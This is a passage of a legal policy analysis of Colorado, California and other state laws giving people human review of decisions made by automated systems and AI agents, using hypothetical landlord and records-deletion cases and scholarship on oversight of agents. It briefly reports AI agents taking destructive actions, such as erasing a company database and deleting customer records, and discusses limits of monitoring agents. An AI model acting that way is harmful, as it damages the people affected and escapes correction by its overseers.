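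The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also in force since January 2026, bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A disparity in results isn't enough to prove intent. The attorney general enforces the act, which doesn't provide an appeal. Texans therefore have much stronger protection when an automated system refuses them surgery than when one refuses them a job.

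Connecticut's 2026 AI law, Senate Bill 5, requires employers to give notice when software is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision. Ogletree Deakins notes that employers also can't use their reliance on AI as a defense to a discrimination claim. Workforce Bulletin's *Connecticut Joins Growing Number of States Regulating Workplace AI* quotes the law's definition, which closely resembles Colorado's and includes scores, rankings and recommendations. The law firms' summaries describe duties to give notice but don't mention a right to human review. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the employment duties apply to systems deployed on or after 1 October 2027, so an employer that deploys its hiring software earlier may not have to give notice.

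New York City relies on audits. Its law on automated hiring tools requires employers to commission a bias audit and publish the results, but under the city's guidance they don't have to act on the findings, according to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. An audit can reveal a pattern that no single applicant could see, but it can't correct an individual applicant's file.

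### The state laws compared

| State and law | Trigger | When a human acts | Main exceptions | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Minnesota**, privacy law, in force | Profiling used in a significant decision | Afterwards, on request; no human reviewer required | Small businesses, insurers, banks, government, health records, job applicants and employees | Attorney general |
| **Connecticut**, amended privacy law, in force | Profiling used in a significant automated decision | Afterwards, if feasible; no human reviewer required; re-evaluation for housing only | Insurers, most banks, HIPAA-covered bodies, nonprofits, job applicants and employees | Attorney general |
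| **California**, SB 1120, in force | Insurer's decision on medical necessity | Before a denial, delay or change | Denials on other grounds | State health plan and insurance regulators |
| **Maryland**, HB 820, in force | Software used in utilization review | Before a denial, delay or change | Decisions outside utilization review | Insurance commissioner |
| **Texas**, SB 815, in force | Finding that care is unnecessary, inappropriate or experimental | Before a denial, with independent review afterwards | Administrative support and fraud detection | Insurance commissioner |
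| **Arizona**, HB 2175, in force | Denial based on medical necessity, with or without AI | Before the denial | Denials on other grounds | State insurance regulator |
| **Washington**, SB 5395, in force | Denial of prior authorization based on medical necessity | Before the denial | Approvals, under certain conditions | State insurance regulator, for private plans |
| **New York**, LOADinG Act, review rules repealed | State agency's use of automated systems | Continuous review required in 2024 text; never took effect | Not applicable | None for human review |
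| **Connecticut**, SB 5, employment duties from October 2027 | Software is a substantial factor in an employment decision | Notice only | Systems deployed before 1 October 2027 | Attorney general |
| **Illinois**, Human Rights Act amendment, in force | AI used in employment decisions | No review required | Errors that aren't discriminatory | Department of Human Rights; courts |
| **Texas**, AI governance act, in force | AI developed or deployed with intent to discriminate | No review required | Unintended disparities | Attorney general |

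## Three views on whether review afterwards can oversee AI agents

Colorado's general law lets a person ask for human review after a decision, while the new health-insurance laws mostly require it before a denial. The politicians, businesses and advocates behind Colorado's 2026 compromise consider review afterwards a proportionate tool. Legal scholars and consumer groups support the right to review but think it achieves little unless people are told the reasons for a decision, the reviewer is open-minded and the right is actually enforced. Scholars of AI agents doubt that humans can control agents by checking their work, which suggests that an appeal can correct one person's case without overseeing the agent.

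The Colorado negotiators and the due process scholars were discussing automated decisions in general. The scholarship on agents is mostly about the people who give agents their tasks, and less about the tenants and job applicants affected by what agents do. Applying each view to whether review afterwards can oversee agents therefore requires a further inference.

### Human effort where someone objects

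In May 2024 the Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 technology companies, wrote to Governor Polis about the appeal right in the 2024 Colorado Act. The association argued that people wouldn't know whether discrimination had caused a decision, so they could appeal it "simply because it was adverse" (The Colorado Sun, 2024). It expected this to burden companies and discourage developers from doing business in the state.

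The objection treats the appeal only as a way to catch discrimination. The tenant in case A lost her lease because of somebody else's late payments, though nobody discriminated against her. The association's argument about volume was stronger. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) reports that some companies and educational institutions warned that unlimited appeals would have diverted most of their staff to handling them.

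The working group that Polis convened in October 2025 kept the right to human review but limited how often it had to be offered. Companies and their trade groups often disagreed with unions and civil rights advocates in the group's private meetings, but in March 2026 the group unanimously agreed on a framework that offered review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Polis said that people would know when software was involved in a life-altering decision. If the decision went against them, they could learn more about it, correct wrong information and "request that a human review the ultimate decision" (Denver Gazette, *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law*, 2026). The law firm Fredrikson describes the resulting law as putting "back-end accountability" ahead of upfront duties to reduce risk.

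This approach can improve accuracy as well as save money. A clerk who reads the tenant's file before the notice goes out sees late payments and has no reason to doubt them, but the tenant knows immediately that they aren't hers. Waiting for objections directs reviewers to cases where someone may have information the software lacked. It also leaves most approvals unreviewed, since few people want a human to reconsider a loan they got.

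Businesses can meanwhile keep the automation they find useful. Roger Gose, a school district's technology director who served on the working group, told the Denver Gazette that small and medium-sized districts didn't have the staff to comply with the 2024 Act. He said most of what districts do would no longer trigger much paperwork under the new framework. The American Fintech Council, which supported the 2026 bill, pointed out that financial institutions already use human review in credit decisions. It asked that any rules account for the cost of "meaningful human review" at scale.

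In AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), a joint letter to Polis, 16 organizations also argued that employment, anti-discrimination and defamation law already protected people whatever technology a company used. Those laws help an applicant whom software rejects because of her race, but they do much less for one whose application the software misread. A general right to review would help the second applicant too. The letter is therefore a better argument against special rules on AI discrimination than against a right to appeal.

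Another argument is that companies will prevent errors to avoid the consequences. The law firm Goodwin makes a version of this argument in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The 2026 Colorado Act divides fault for discrimination between developers and deployers and stops them from shifting it by contract, so both may test their software anyway to prove that they took reasonable care. The working group's framework had not restricted such contracts, so this incentive came from the legislature's later changes. It also depends on the threat of a discrimination claim. An appeal only takes some staff time and perhaps reverses a decision, which gives a business much less reason to test anything.

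Michelle Daily, an attorney and veterinarian, testified to the legislature that she applied for scientific-writing jobs at 60 and couldn't get a single interview. A career coach later told her that AI programs were rejecting her because she had too much experience and an unusual range of degrees. She called the bill "not ideal" but said human review would have made a difference, according to The Sum & Substance's *Polis immediately signs regulatory-review, artificial-intelligence bills into law* (2026). Her example is persuasive because a person could easily see the value of a qualification that a filter had counted against her. But she needed a career coach to find out what had happened, so notice would have mattered as much as review.

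Big technology companies and the ACLU of Colorado both supported the bill, and it passed the two chambers by a combined 91 votes to 7. That breadth of support shows that the compromise was acceptable, but it doesn't show that review works. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both the 2024 and the 2026 Acts, called the 2026 Act a bill "that nobody's thrilled with but that everyone can live with". Representative Javier Mabrey voted for it because "some regulation is better than none" (The Center Square, *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation*, 2026), but said Coloradans deserved much stronger protection. PYMNTS reported that Dennis Dougherty of the Colorado AFL-CIO was "cautiously optimistic".

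These statements concern decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and health care, and the speakers didn't address agents that act on their own. Their reasoning could be extended to agents, since a tenant who receives a non-renewal notice needs the same thing whether a clerk, a scoring tool or an agent produced it. If an agent handles 10,000 routine tasks and 50 people object, the business's reviewers can concentrate on those 50. This argument works well for case A but poorly for case B, because the customers whose records the agent deleted have received no decision to object to.

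### What a fair hearing needs

Legal scholars were writing about challenges to automated decisions long before Colorado's legislature took up the issue. They started from due process, the constitutional rule that the government must give people notice and a chance to be heard when it takes away something important. Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) examined government systems that ended people's Medicaid and food stamps, kept travelers off planes and started proceedings against parents who supposedly owed child support.

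Citron argues that automation can leave the right to a hearing in place while making the hearing nearly useless. A notice that doesn't explain the decision discourages some people from asking for a hearing and leaves the rest with nothing specific to dispute. The software may also lack an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules it applied at each step, so nobody can reconstruct what it did. And if the hearing officer believes that computers rarely make mistakes, the person has to challenge that belief as well as the decision.

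One of Citron's main examples is CBMS, the computer system that Colorado used for public benefits. It kept no audit trails. Programmers changed some of the rules when they translated them into code, and the software asked people applying for food stamps whether they were "beggars". An error may have caused CBMS to apply illegal income and asset limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid. A patient could have proved her income at a hearing and still lost, because the mistake was in the limit written into the code.

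Citron proposed that agencies build audit trails into their systems, train hearing officers about automation bias and require them to explain in detail how much they relied on the computer. Studies had found that people trained about automation bias were more likely to scrutinize a system's suggestions. The 2026 Colorado Act requires training for reviewers but doesn't specify that it must cover automation bias.

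Citron's analysis also suggests that replacing a hearing officer solves the problem of a personal connection to one of the parties but may not solve that of excessive trust in computers, since the next officer probably trusts them too. A company could therefore appoint an independent reviewer, who had no part in the original decision, and still get the same deference to the software.

Cost is another obstacle. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the benefit of an extra safeguard against the burden of providing it. Suppose an expert charges $40,000 to find the fault in a benefits system, and the family at the hearing stands to lose $4,000 of medical care. A judge would probably refuse to require the expert. But if the same fault affects 1,000 families, finding it once protects $4 million of care. Citron wanted courts to count those other cases. The same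 reasoning applies to what is "commercially reasonable" in Colorado, because an audit that looks too expensive for one tenant may cost little per person when spread across everyone the agent has scored.

A review can also come too late to be fair. In Citron's account, due process begins with an agency giving reasons for its "intended actions", so the person can respond before it acts. A landlord that sends its explanation with the non-renewal notice has already acted. A stay, which puts the decision on hold during the review, would partly make up for this.

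### From government agencies to companies

Constitutional due process binds the government, not private landlords or employers. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) applied its principles to automated scoring more widely. They argued that regulators should be able to test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy, and that people should have a meaningful chance to challenge adverse decisions based on scores that miscategorize them.

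Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, made the fullest case for an individual right. American proposals at the time concentrated on rules for whole systems, such as assessments before launch, and Kaminski and Urban wanted a right to contest "in addition" to those rules. Colorado's legislature has since kept the individual right and dropped the impact assessments. Their paper therefore supports a right like Colorado's but does not support relying on it alone.

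They classify ways of contesting a decision by whether the law sets precise rules or looser standards, and by whether it regulates only the procedure or also gives people a substantive entitlement. "Answer within 45 days" is a rule about procedure, whereas "to the extent commercially reasonable" is a standard. A substantive entitlement, such as a ban on refusing a tenant because of another person's debts, would affect who should win. Colorado's and California's provisions on human review are almost entirely about procedure, so a landlord can follow every step and still refuse a tenant for a poor reason.

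Consumer groups have focused on whether people can use the right and what happens when a company ignores it. In Consumer Reports' *Colorado General Assembly passes artificial intelligence consumer protection bill*, the policy analyst Grace Gedye said the explanations and appeals in the 2024 Act were a step in the right direction and would need aggressive enforcement. She said the real measure would be "whether consumers can easily make use of their new rights". Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told The Colorado Sun that the 2024 Act's enforcement provisions were very weak, though he thought the bill was as good as he could have hoped for.

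Consumer Reports also warned about exceptions. The 2024 Act excluded any "narrow procedural task" without defining the term, so companies might have applied it to résumé screening. The 2026 Act keeps the phrase but limits it to tasks that neither produce a prediction or inference about a person nor materially influence the decision, which closes most of the loophole. Companies can still withhold trade secrets, which the group also criticized.

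In Consumer Reports' *What You Need to Know About Colorado's AI Law*, consumer, worker and civil rights groups asked the legislature either to let people sue or to give the attorney general enough resources to enforce the Act. But the 2026 Act doesn't let people sue, and it funds less than half of one job. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) criticizes the loss of the safety and testing duties and notes that people can obtain human review only "in some cases". Government Technology had noted the same limit in the working group's framework in March.

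These scholars and advocates were also writing about automated decisions in general, but the argument for audit trails is stronger for agents. CBMS made many small determinations to reach one result, and an agent does the same with more freedom to choose its steps. If the landlord in case A had kept a record of each step, a reviewer could see that the agent had read the stranger's late payments before it calculated the score. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) recounts that people who challenged the early automated benefits systems had no such record, and deference to computers also limited the value of review by judges.

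Individual appeals are also limited when an agent repeats one mistake in hundreds of files, because each person has to discover and prove the same fault. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* recommends several forms of a group right to contest AI systems. With such a right, the tenants in case A could challenge the agent's cut-off together instead of one file at a time.

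### Redress without oversight

Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has raised the most developed doubts about human checks on AI agents. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares them with human agents such as employees and brokers, who act on behalf of someone else, called the principal. Principals control human agents with incentives beforehand, monitoring during the work and enforcement afterwards. Kolt argues that all three may fail when the agent is software.

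Bonuses and threats of dismissal motivate humans but not, by default, AI models. They also address self-interest, while AI agents often fail through incompetence, as when a customer service agent gives wrong information about an unfamiliar situation. Penalties afterwards have the same weakness, since fines and a bad reputation don't deter software.

Monitoring is the closest of the three to human review. It becomes expensive when agents work at superhuman speed and scale, and some of their work, such as the business decisions in running an online store, is hard to judge even with unlimited time. Agents can also create other agents to do part of a task, which gives a supervisor more to follow. Kolt concludes that human oversight alone is not an adequate solution. He quotes Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price on the circularity of building systems to outperform humans and then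 relying on humans to catch their mistakes. Kaminski also co-wrote the case for a right to contest AI, which is compatible with this position because a person can deserve a hearing even if hearings are a poor way to supervise the software.

Kolt is writing about how people and society can govern agents, so applying his argument to a tenant's appeal goes beyond what he claims. Part of the argument doesn't apply, because an appeal puts pressure on the landlord, who cares about money even though the agent doesn't. Kolt's point that monitoring finds problems but doesn't prevent them applies better, since an appeal is a late form of monitoring that begins only when the affected person notices something.

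One of Kolt's examples shows how much an appeal could miss. A user gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Kolt warns that an agent running an online business might engage in unfair price discrimination or buy products that do serious environmental damage. Suppose it does both, and also spends most of the money on goods that nobody wants. The customers who paid more don't know that others paid less. People living near a factory that pollutes to make the products are harmed, but the agent made no decision about them. The user knows about the loss, but the money is gone. A right to human review would help none of these people, even if the reviewer did the job well.

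Colorado's negotiators could fairly answer that they never intended appeals to control pollution or bad investments, and that other laws deal with those. That answer is good as long as other controls exist, but it is less convincing for the uses the 2026 Act covers, because the Act requires so few other controls.

Kolt instead proposes building new technical and legal infrastructure around three principles. Inclusivity means designing agents to serve interests beyond those of a single user. Visibility means being able to see what agents do, and liability means settling who pays for the harm. He is wary of using other AI agents as monitors. They could work at the necessary speed, but they can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch, and people may trust the arrangement too much.

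*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a July assessment of the literature, describes a proposal for "law-following AI", agents built to refuse illegal actions even if their users order them. It criticizes this proposal and Kolt's for relying on the common law of agency and leaving out other legal traditions. A law-following agent would still make plenty of lawful mistakes. One that rejects a job applicant because it overlooked ten years of experience has probably broken no law, but the applicant still needs someone to read her résumé. Controls on what agents may do would therefore reduce the need for appeals but not remove it.

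### Common ground

All three camps want people to be able to find out what the software did. Polis put notice first in his description of the Colorado framework, Citron made it the basis of a fair hearing, and Kolt includes visibility among his principles. None of their arguments rules out correcting the tenant's file in case A and reconsidering her renewal.

They can also agree that one complaint may help many people. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* argues that a challenge to a specific government AI decision can uncover systemic errors and save money in the long run. The benefit depends on whether the organization looks for the same error in other cases. If the landlord corrects one tenant's file without checking whether the agent mixed up others, the next affected tenant has to make a new complaint.

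The due process scholars and the agent scholars are closer than their subjects suggest, because both would add controls before the decision. Citron wanted agencies to test software before launch, during its introduction and whenever policies changed, because finding a defect in advance costs less than uncovering it through individual cases. The supporters of Colorado's compromise accepted the removal of several duties that apply before a decision, so their position depends more on review afterwards.

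### The facts they disagree about

The disagreement is partly about values, such as how much a business should spend to be fair to one person, but much of it depends on facts. Looking at the quality of the review alone can't settle it, because the number of mistakes repaired also depends on how many lead to decisions that can be appealed, how many people appeal, and how many corrections arrive in time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents make 1,000 harmful mistakes. If 400 of them lead to a decision that the affected person can appeal, 10 percent of those people ask for a review, and reviewers correct half of the mistakes they see, then 20 people get a correction. If five of those corrections come too late to help, review has repaired 15 of the 1,000 mistakes. If instead 900 mistakes lead to appealable decisions, half of the people appeal, reviewers correct 80 percent of the mistakes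 they see, and 90 percent of the corrections arrive in time, review repairs 324.

**What can people appeal?** Review afterwards is most useful if agents mainly do harm through decisions about identifiable people, like the non-renewals in case A. If the harm is more often like case B, with deleted records and misdirected payments, better reasons and more independent reviewers won't fix it. The answer depends on how the law defines a decision and on what businesses let agents do.

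**Do appeals correct errors?** Colorado's compromise relies on people with good grounds coming forward and on reviewers recognizing mistakes. Citron's work gives reasons to doubt both, but also suggests remedies that might improve both. A reviewer can also reverse a decision that the software got right. But the calculation above leaves out prevention. If a company fixes the agent after one successful appeal, that appeal may prevent hundreds of later mistakes.

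**Can review come in time?** A correction after six weeks still helps a tenant with three months left on the lease. It helps an applicant much less if the apartment has gone to somebody else, and it doesn't help at all if the agent has permanently erased the only copy of a record. A stay helps in the first two cases if it begins early enough. In the third, a human or a technical limit has to stop the agent before it acts.

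## Which actions of an AI agent can be appealed

In Colorado, a person can ask for a review only if the software processed personal data, it helped make a decision about an individual, the decision concerned a covered field such as housing or work, the software influenced the decision enough, and the outcome was adverse. California's conditions are similar, except that the software must have replaced the human decision-maker and the decision must have provided or denied something. An agent that acts alone easily meets the condition on influence, but much of the harm it can do does not meet all the others.

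No court has yet applied either state's rules to an agent, so any answer for now is an interpretation of the text.

### Personal data and a decision about someone

Most agents that deal with customers process personal data, because they read names, messages and payment histories, but fewer of their actions are decisions about an individual. If a landlord's agent stops taking applications for a building, 200 people may lose a chance to live there, but the agent hasn't assessed any of them. If it raises every rent in the building by 8 percent, each tenant is worse off, but Colorado wouldn't count the new price as adverse because no tenant has worse terms than similar tenants.

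The wording of Colorado's law also suits scoring software better than agents. ADMT must "generate output" that is used in a "decision, judgment, or determination" about an individual. A tenant's score of 55 plainly qualifies. The agent in case B labeled some customer records as duplicates and deleted them. The label is an output too, but it describes a record, so the company could argue that the agent made a decision about its database and not about any customer.

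The definition of a covered decision is broader, because it includes an "action made about a consumer". That should defeat the argument that an agent acted without making a decision, for example when it cancels a lease renewal without first calculating a score.

### The covered fields and the outcome

Neither state's law covers most of what agents buy, sell and repair. When an agent erased PocketOS's database, people lost car rental reservations, which are not on either state's list. Colorado covers work only if it creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so a delivery company's agent could drop a freelance courier without the company having to offer a review.

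Colorado also excludes activities relating to technology used for "system reliability". The company in case B could rely on this exclusion even if it were a bank, since its agent was trying to repair a fault. The exclusion probably wouldn't cover a later decision to close a customer's account because her record was missing.

An agent can also cause harm in a covered field without an adverse outcome. If it emails one tenant's bank statements to another, it seriously invades the first tenant's privacy but doesn't affect her housing. If it approves an applicant for an apartment she can't afford, she can't appeal the approval in Colorado. California's rules cover the "provision or denial" of housing, as Zweifel-Keegan notes, so they can also apply to an approval.

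Some agents may never reach a decision because they keep asking for documents. In one example from the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, an employer removed an applicant from the pool because her information was incomplete, and had to tell her what was missing. The Department therefore treated a rejection over paperwork as an adverse outcome, but the draft didn't address applications that stay open indefinitely.

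### How much influence is enough

Colorado's "materially influence" test has two parts. The output must be a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning one large enough to matter. It must also affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying or limiting the options. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law asked for comments on two definitions of a de minimis factor. Under Standard 1, a factor was de minimis only if its effect on the outcome was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". It didn't become de minimis simply because other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor was de minimis if it wasn't a "substantial factor", and it might not be substantial if independent information played a "significantly larger role".

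Suppose an employer scores job applicants out of 100, with 90 points for interviews and 10 for an AI assessment. Ana gets 80 for her interviews and 2 from the AI, a total of 82. Ben gets 78 and 7, a total of 85, and is hired, though Ana would have been hired on the interview scores alone.

Under Standard 1, Ana could ask for a review because the AI score had more than a trivial effect. Under Standard 2, the employer could argue that the interviews, which had nine times the weight, played a significantly larger role. Ana would have a good reply, because Standard 2 also depended on whether the other information was consistent with the outcome, and the interviews favored her. But she would need to know the numbers to make that argument.

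Under both standards, software was presumed to influence a decision if it produced scores or rankings, limited the options, set a threshold, or produced output that the deployer used to screen what the decision-maker saw. In August, Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) advised employers to expect the standard to cover any tool that ranks or scores people, whichever one the state adopted.

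The standards differed on how a deployer could rebut the presumption. Under Standard 1, it could show that the decision-maker:

- recorded an independent judgment before seeing the output
- never saw the output
- departed from it
- relied on a documented, consistently applied factor, such as a minimum grade average

Under Standard 2, the deployer needed evidence that the decision-maker had independently reviewed substantial other information supporting the outcome, and had the authority and knowledge to decide on that basis. An employer whose recruiters see the AI score first would find this standard easier to meet, as long as the recruiters then read the rest of the file.

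The Department chose Standard 2 for its October interim draft, and Crenshaw welcomed the choice on behalf of business. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had complained in its *Comment on Colorado ADMT* that Colorado's main definitions were broader than California's. They are broader, but mostly because the legislature wrote them that way. The attorney general can clarify "materially influence" but can't replace it with California's test.

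Standard 1 is closer to the ordinary meaning of "de minimis", which is "trivial". The best argument for Standard 2 is that the Act separately excludes "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses". If "de minimis" meant only "trivial", that exclusion would add very little.

The adopted rules probably keep Standard 2. The rebuttal evidence Staney quotes from them includes "an independent review or analysis of substantial information", which nearly matches Standard 2's wording. It also includes a decision that differed from the output, which comes from Standard 1, and enough time for the review, which neither standard mentioned. A business should still check how the adopted text defines a de minimis factor.

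### When an agent decides alone

The non-renewal in case A would meet either standard, because the landlord relied on the agent's score and no human judgment. But the presumption may not apply to an agent that acts alone. As Staney quotes the adopted rule, the presumption applies when the deployer reviews the output "before or during the decision-making process", and nobody on the landlord's staff reviewed this one. Without the presumption, the attorney general would have to prove influence, but that is easy when the score was the only basis for the decision.

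Approving the agent's plan in advance wouldn't change the result. Suppose a property manager agrees that the agent should score every tenant and send notices to those below 60. No scores exist at that point, so the manager can't weigh a tenant's score against her file. In Colorado, the approval therefore shouldn't rebut a claim that the score influenced the decision. It also shouldn't count as human involvement in California, where a person must analyze the output. Having another agent check the scores wouldn't help either, because that check is also software output.

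### When routing becomes deciding

Colorado's definition of ADMT excludes a tool that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. An assistant that drafts a refusal letter for a manager to check is therefore excluded, but the agent in case A is not, because it also scores tenants and sends letters that nobody reads first. The Act separately excludes routine "administrative routing" and "customer service triage" from covered decisions, unless they materially influence who gets something.

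An agent that sorts files is making a decision about a person when the sorting changes that person's chances. Suppose an employer receives 500 applications for one job, and its agent puts 60 in a "priority" folder and 440 in a "later" folder. A recruiter reads the 60 and hires one of those applicants. Nobody formally rejected the other 440, but the agent's sorting determined whether a human would consider them.

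Those 440 people should be able to ask for a review in Colorado, because the agent classified them and limited the recruiter's options. The August presumption expressly included output used to "screen data made available to the decision-maker". Staney's quotation from the adopted rule doesn't include those words, so an employer should check whether the full rule does. Sending each application to the nearest office would have been ordinary routing if every office had read all its files.

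California's test should lead to the same conclusion. The recruiter's careful reading counts as human involvement for the 60 applicants in the "priority" folder, but it had no effect on the decision to ignore the rest.

Summaries are harder to classify. An agent might reduce each application to five lines and leave out someone's ten years of experience. Colorado's law excludes summaries prepared for human review unless the system produces a score, recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the outcome. The August notice defined an inference to include any "non-objective conclusion", and deciding what to leave out arguably involves such a conclusion. But the employer would probably win if the recruiter had access to the full application, and the applicant is unlikely to find out about the omission.

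### Chatbots and general-purpose assistants

Another exclusion covers technology that communicates with consumers in natural language to answer questions, make recommendations or generate content. It applies only if nobody has marketed, configured or intended the technology for use in a covered decision, and an acceptable use policy prohibits that use.

A leasing chatbot that answers questions about parking would qualify if it had such a policy. It no longer qualifies if the landlord configures it to ask about income and tell people whether they are eligible, even if the policy prohibits that use.

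The exclusion also covers only technology that provides information or content. An agent that changes records and cancels leases does more than that, so it probably falls outside the exclusion, even if the same model powers an ordinary chatbot.

Companies may start using general-purpose agents for covered decisions without planning to. Staney reports that in December OpenAI turned on its Dots agents by default for enterprise customers and described them as able to "take on ongoing responsibilities". A recruiter might ask such an agent to keep an inbox in order, and it might file the weaker applicants under "not now". The August draft defined "deploy" as using software in a way that materially influences a covered decision, whether or not the company intended this. The employer could therefore owe those applicants notices and reviews even if it never bought a hiring tool.

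### Six actions classified

The table gives the most likely answer for six actions, assuming no human checked them first. For California, "covered" means the ADMT rules apply, though the business may offer an opt-out instead of an appeal.

| Agent's action | Colorado: can the person ask for a review? | California: is the action covered? |
|---|---|---|
| **A landlord's agent sends a non-renewal notice** (case A) | Yes. It ends the tenant's housing, and the agent's score was the only basis. | Yes, if the landlord is large enough for the rules to apply. |
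| **An operations agent deletes records and misdirects payments** (case B) | Probably not. The agent was repairing a system, not deciding on a customer's access to something in a covered field. | Probably not. The company didn't provide or deny a listed service. |
| **A bank's agent freezes a checking account** | Not if the purpose was to prevent fraud. Probably yes if the agent predicted that the customer would overdraw. | Probably not. The state's privacy law exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law. |
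| **An employer's agent drops a job application before a recruiter sees it** | Yes. The applicant lost her chance of selection. | Yes, but the hiring exception may remove both the opt-out and the appeal. |
| **An insurer's agent refuses a claim for a damaged house** | Usually not. Claims are in a covered field, but insurers under the state's separate algorithm law count as complying. | No. Insurance is not on the list. |
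| **A shopper's agent buys the wrong washing machine** | No. Household goods are not a covered field. | No, for the same reason. |

The frozen bank account is the hardest case to classify because it depends on why the agent froze the account. The August draft included checking accounts among financial services and used a closed account as an example of an adverse outcome. But a bank might tell its agent only to "prevent losses", which could mean losses from fraud or from unpaid overdrafts. If the agent doesn't record which risk it acted on, the bank can say it suspected fraud, and the customer will have trouble proving otherwise.

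If an insurer doesn't count as complying under the separate law, the Act requires it to send the notice due after an adverse outcome, but that provision doesn't mention human review. The insurer could argue that it owes only the notice. The better reading is that it also owes human review, because the notice must explain the right to a review and how to request one.

The shopper's purchase could still lead to a covered decision by someone else. In Colorado, if her agent applies for an installment plan and the lender's software refuses her, she can ask the lender for a review. She has no right to a review of her agent's choice of plan.

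Case B can also lead to a decision that a person can appeal. Suppose the company is a lender, and its agent credits a borrower's payment to the wrong account. She then appears to be in arrears, and the lender's software sends her debt to collections. The adopted Colorado rules count debt collection as a financial service, so she can probably ask for a review of that decision. She would have had no such right when the agent misapplied the payment, although a correction would have been most useful then.

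### Which step is the decision

Suppose the landlord in case A divides the work among four agents. One matches payment records to tenants, another summarizes complaints, another calculates the scores and applies the cut-off, and the last writes and sends the notices. The matching agent attaches someone else's late payments to the tenant's file.

The covered decision most plausibly happens when the scoring agent applies the cut-off, because the tenant then loses her chance to renew. Sending the notice isn't the covered decision, because Colorado excludes the "communication of decisions".

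The Act also excludes data processing, unless it materially influences a covered decision. The landlord might claim this exclusion for the record matching, but the mismatch pushed the tenant below the cut-off. A reviewer should therefore check the matching as well, because one who examined only the scoring agent would find that it had worked correctly on the data it received.

The August draft would have required the landlord's notice to describe the role of the software, of any human reviewers and of "other ADMT or similar systems", which would have helped the tenant discover that several systems took part. To comply, the landlord would have needed to keep track of its agents, which is harder if one agent can start others to do part of the work.

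### When a vendor runs the agent

Many companies will pay a vendor to run an agent for them. The Act defines a deployer as a person doing business in Colorado that "deploys" covered software, but it doesn't define "deploys". In August the Department asked whether its rules should make the deployer responsible for all the duties when a vendor operates the system, and whether vendors should have to help with requests for data and corrections.

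One of the draft's examples suggested that the client should be responsible. In it, an insurer hired a claims administrator, which used its software to refuse a home insurance claim. The insurer had to send the notice, even though the administrator made the decision.

The Department also asked who should be responsible when a staffing agency's software screens people for an employer. Suppose the agency's AI agent interviews 300 applicants for a warehouse job and sends the employer the five it ranks highest. The other 295 have dealt only with the agency. Under the August definition of "deploy", both companies could count as deployers, because the agency uses the rankings to choose the five and the employer relies on them to hire.

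Both companies could be needed to review one of those rejections. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, but the agency can't make the employer hire anyone, and the employer may never have received the applicant's file. Their contract could solve this by letting the agency's reviewer add a name to the shortlist. Otherwise, each company might refer the applicant to the other.

Vendors also make it harder to determine where data came from. According to Crenshaw, the interim draft presumed that a deployer knew the source of any information a vendor used on its behalf. The Chamber wanted to remove this presumption and require a deployer to disclose only its direct source. A landlord can demand this information from its vendor before signing a contract, but a tenant has no contract with the vendor and can't demand it.

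### What developers must pass on

An agent often has several developers. For example, one company trains a general-purpose model, another builds a leasing agent on it, and the landlord adjusts the agent's settings. The August draft called a company in the middle a "midstream developer" if it built covered software into its own covered product and supplied that product to others.

A midstream developer had to make reasonable efforts to obtain the documentation for the software it built on, and pass it all to the next company. Under the Act, this documentation includes intended uses, known limitations, categories of training data, and instructions for monitoring and human review. The draft's example was a company that builds an application on other firms' large language models and sells it to customers who add their own data.

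There may be few documents to pass on, because the Act requires documentation only for software that its developer marketed, configured or licensed for covered decisions. The maker of a component isn't a developer if somebody built the component into such software without the maker's actual knowledge. A model company that forbids the use of its model in housing decisions may therefore owe no documents, even though the model is used to assess tenants. The draft also mentioned only customers who "further" configure the product before using it, so a landlord that uses a ready-made agent without configuring it might not receive the upstream documents.

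The same gap affects updates. Developers must tell deployers within a reasonable time about changes likely to affect a covered system's results. If the model company releases a new version and tenants' scores fall, the leasing company would have to report the change once it knew or should have known about it, but the model company might have no duty to tell the leasing company.

### Whether anyone can state the reasons

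The August draft's duty to explain the principal reasons for a decision is harder to meet when several agents and vendors are involved, because there may be no one who knows those reasons.

The explanation doesn't have to cover everything that happened inside a model. In case A, the landlord could probably comply by telling the tenant that late payments had lowered her score. This would accurately describe the agent's reasoning, even though the payments weren't hers, and she would know what to dispute.

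To give that answer, the landlord needs a record of what each agent received and passed on. The landlord could also rerun the scoring without the late payments to see whether the result changes. Asking the agent for an explanation and copying it into the notice would be risky, because the explanation might be plausible but wrong.

A landlord whose vendor withholds information would be excused for only some gaps in the notice. The Act requires disclosure of the software's version and data sources only as far as the developer has provided them, but the duty to describe the software's role in the decision has no such limit. If the final rules keep the August requirement, a landlord that can't find out why its vendor's agent rejected a tenant will violate them even if the tenant never asks for a review.

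## Whether people appeal and whether reviewers correct mistakes

Neither Colorado nor California has data on its human review provision yet, because the duties don't apply until 1 January 2027. The closest evidence comes from health insurance, where patients can already appeal refusals, and from experiments in which people check AI output. There is also evidence from Michigan, which took the rare step of re-examining tens of thousands of fraud accusations that nobody had appealed.

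### How many people appeal

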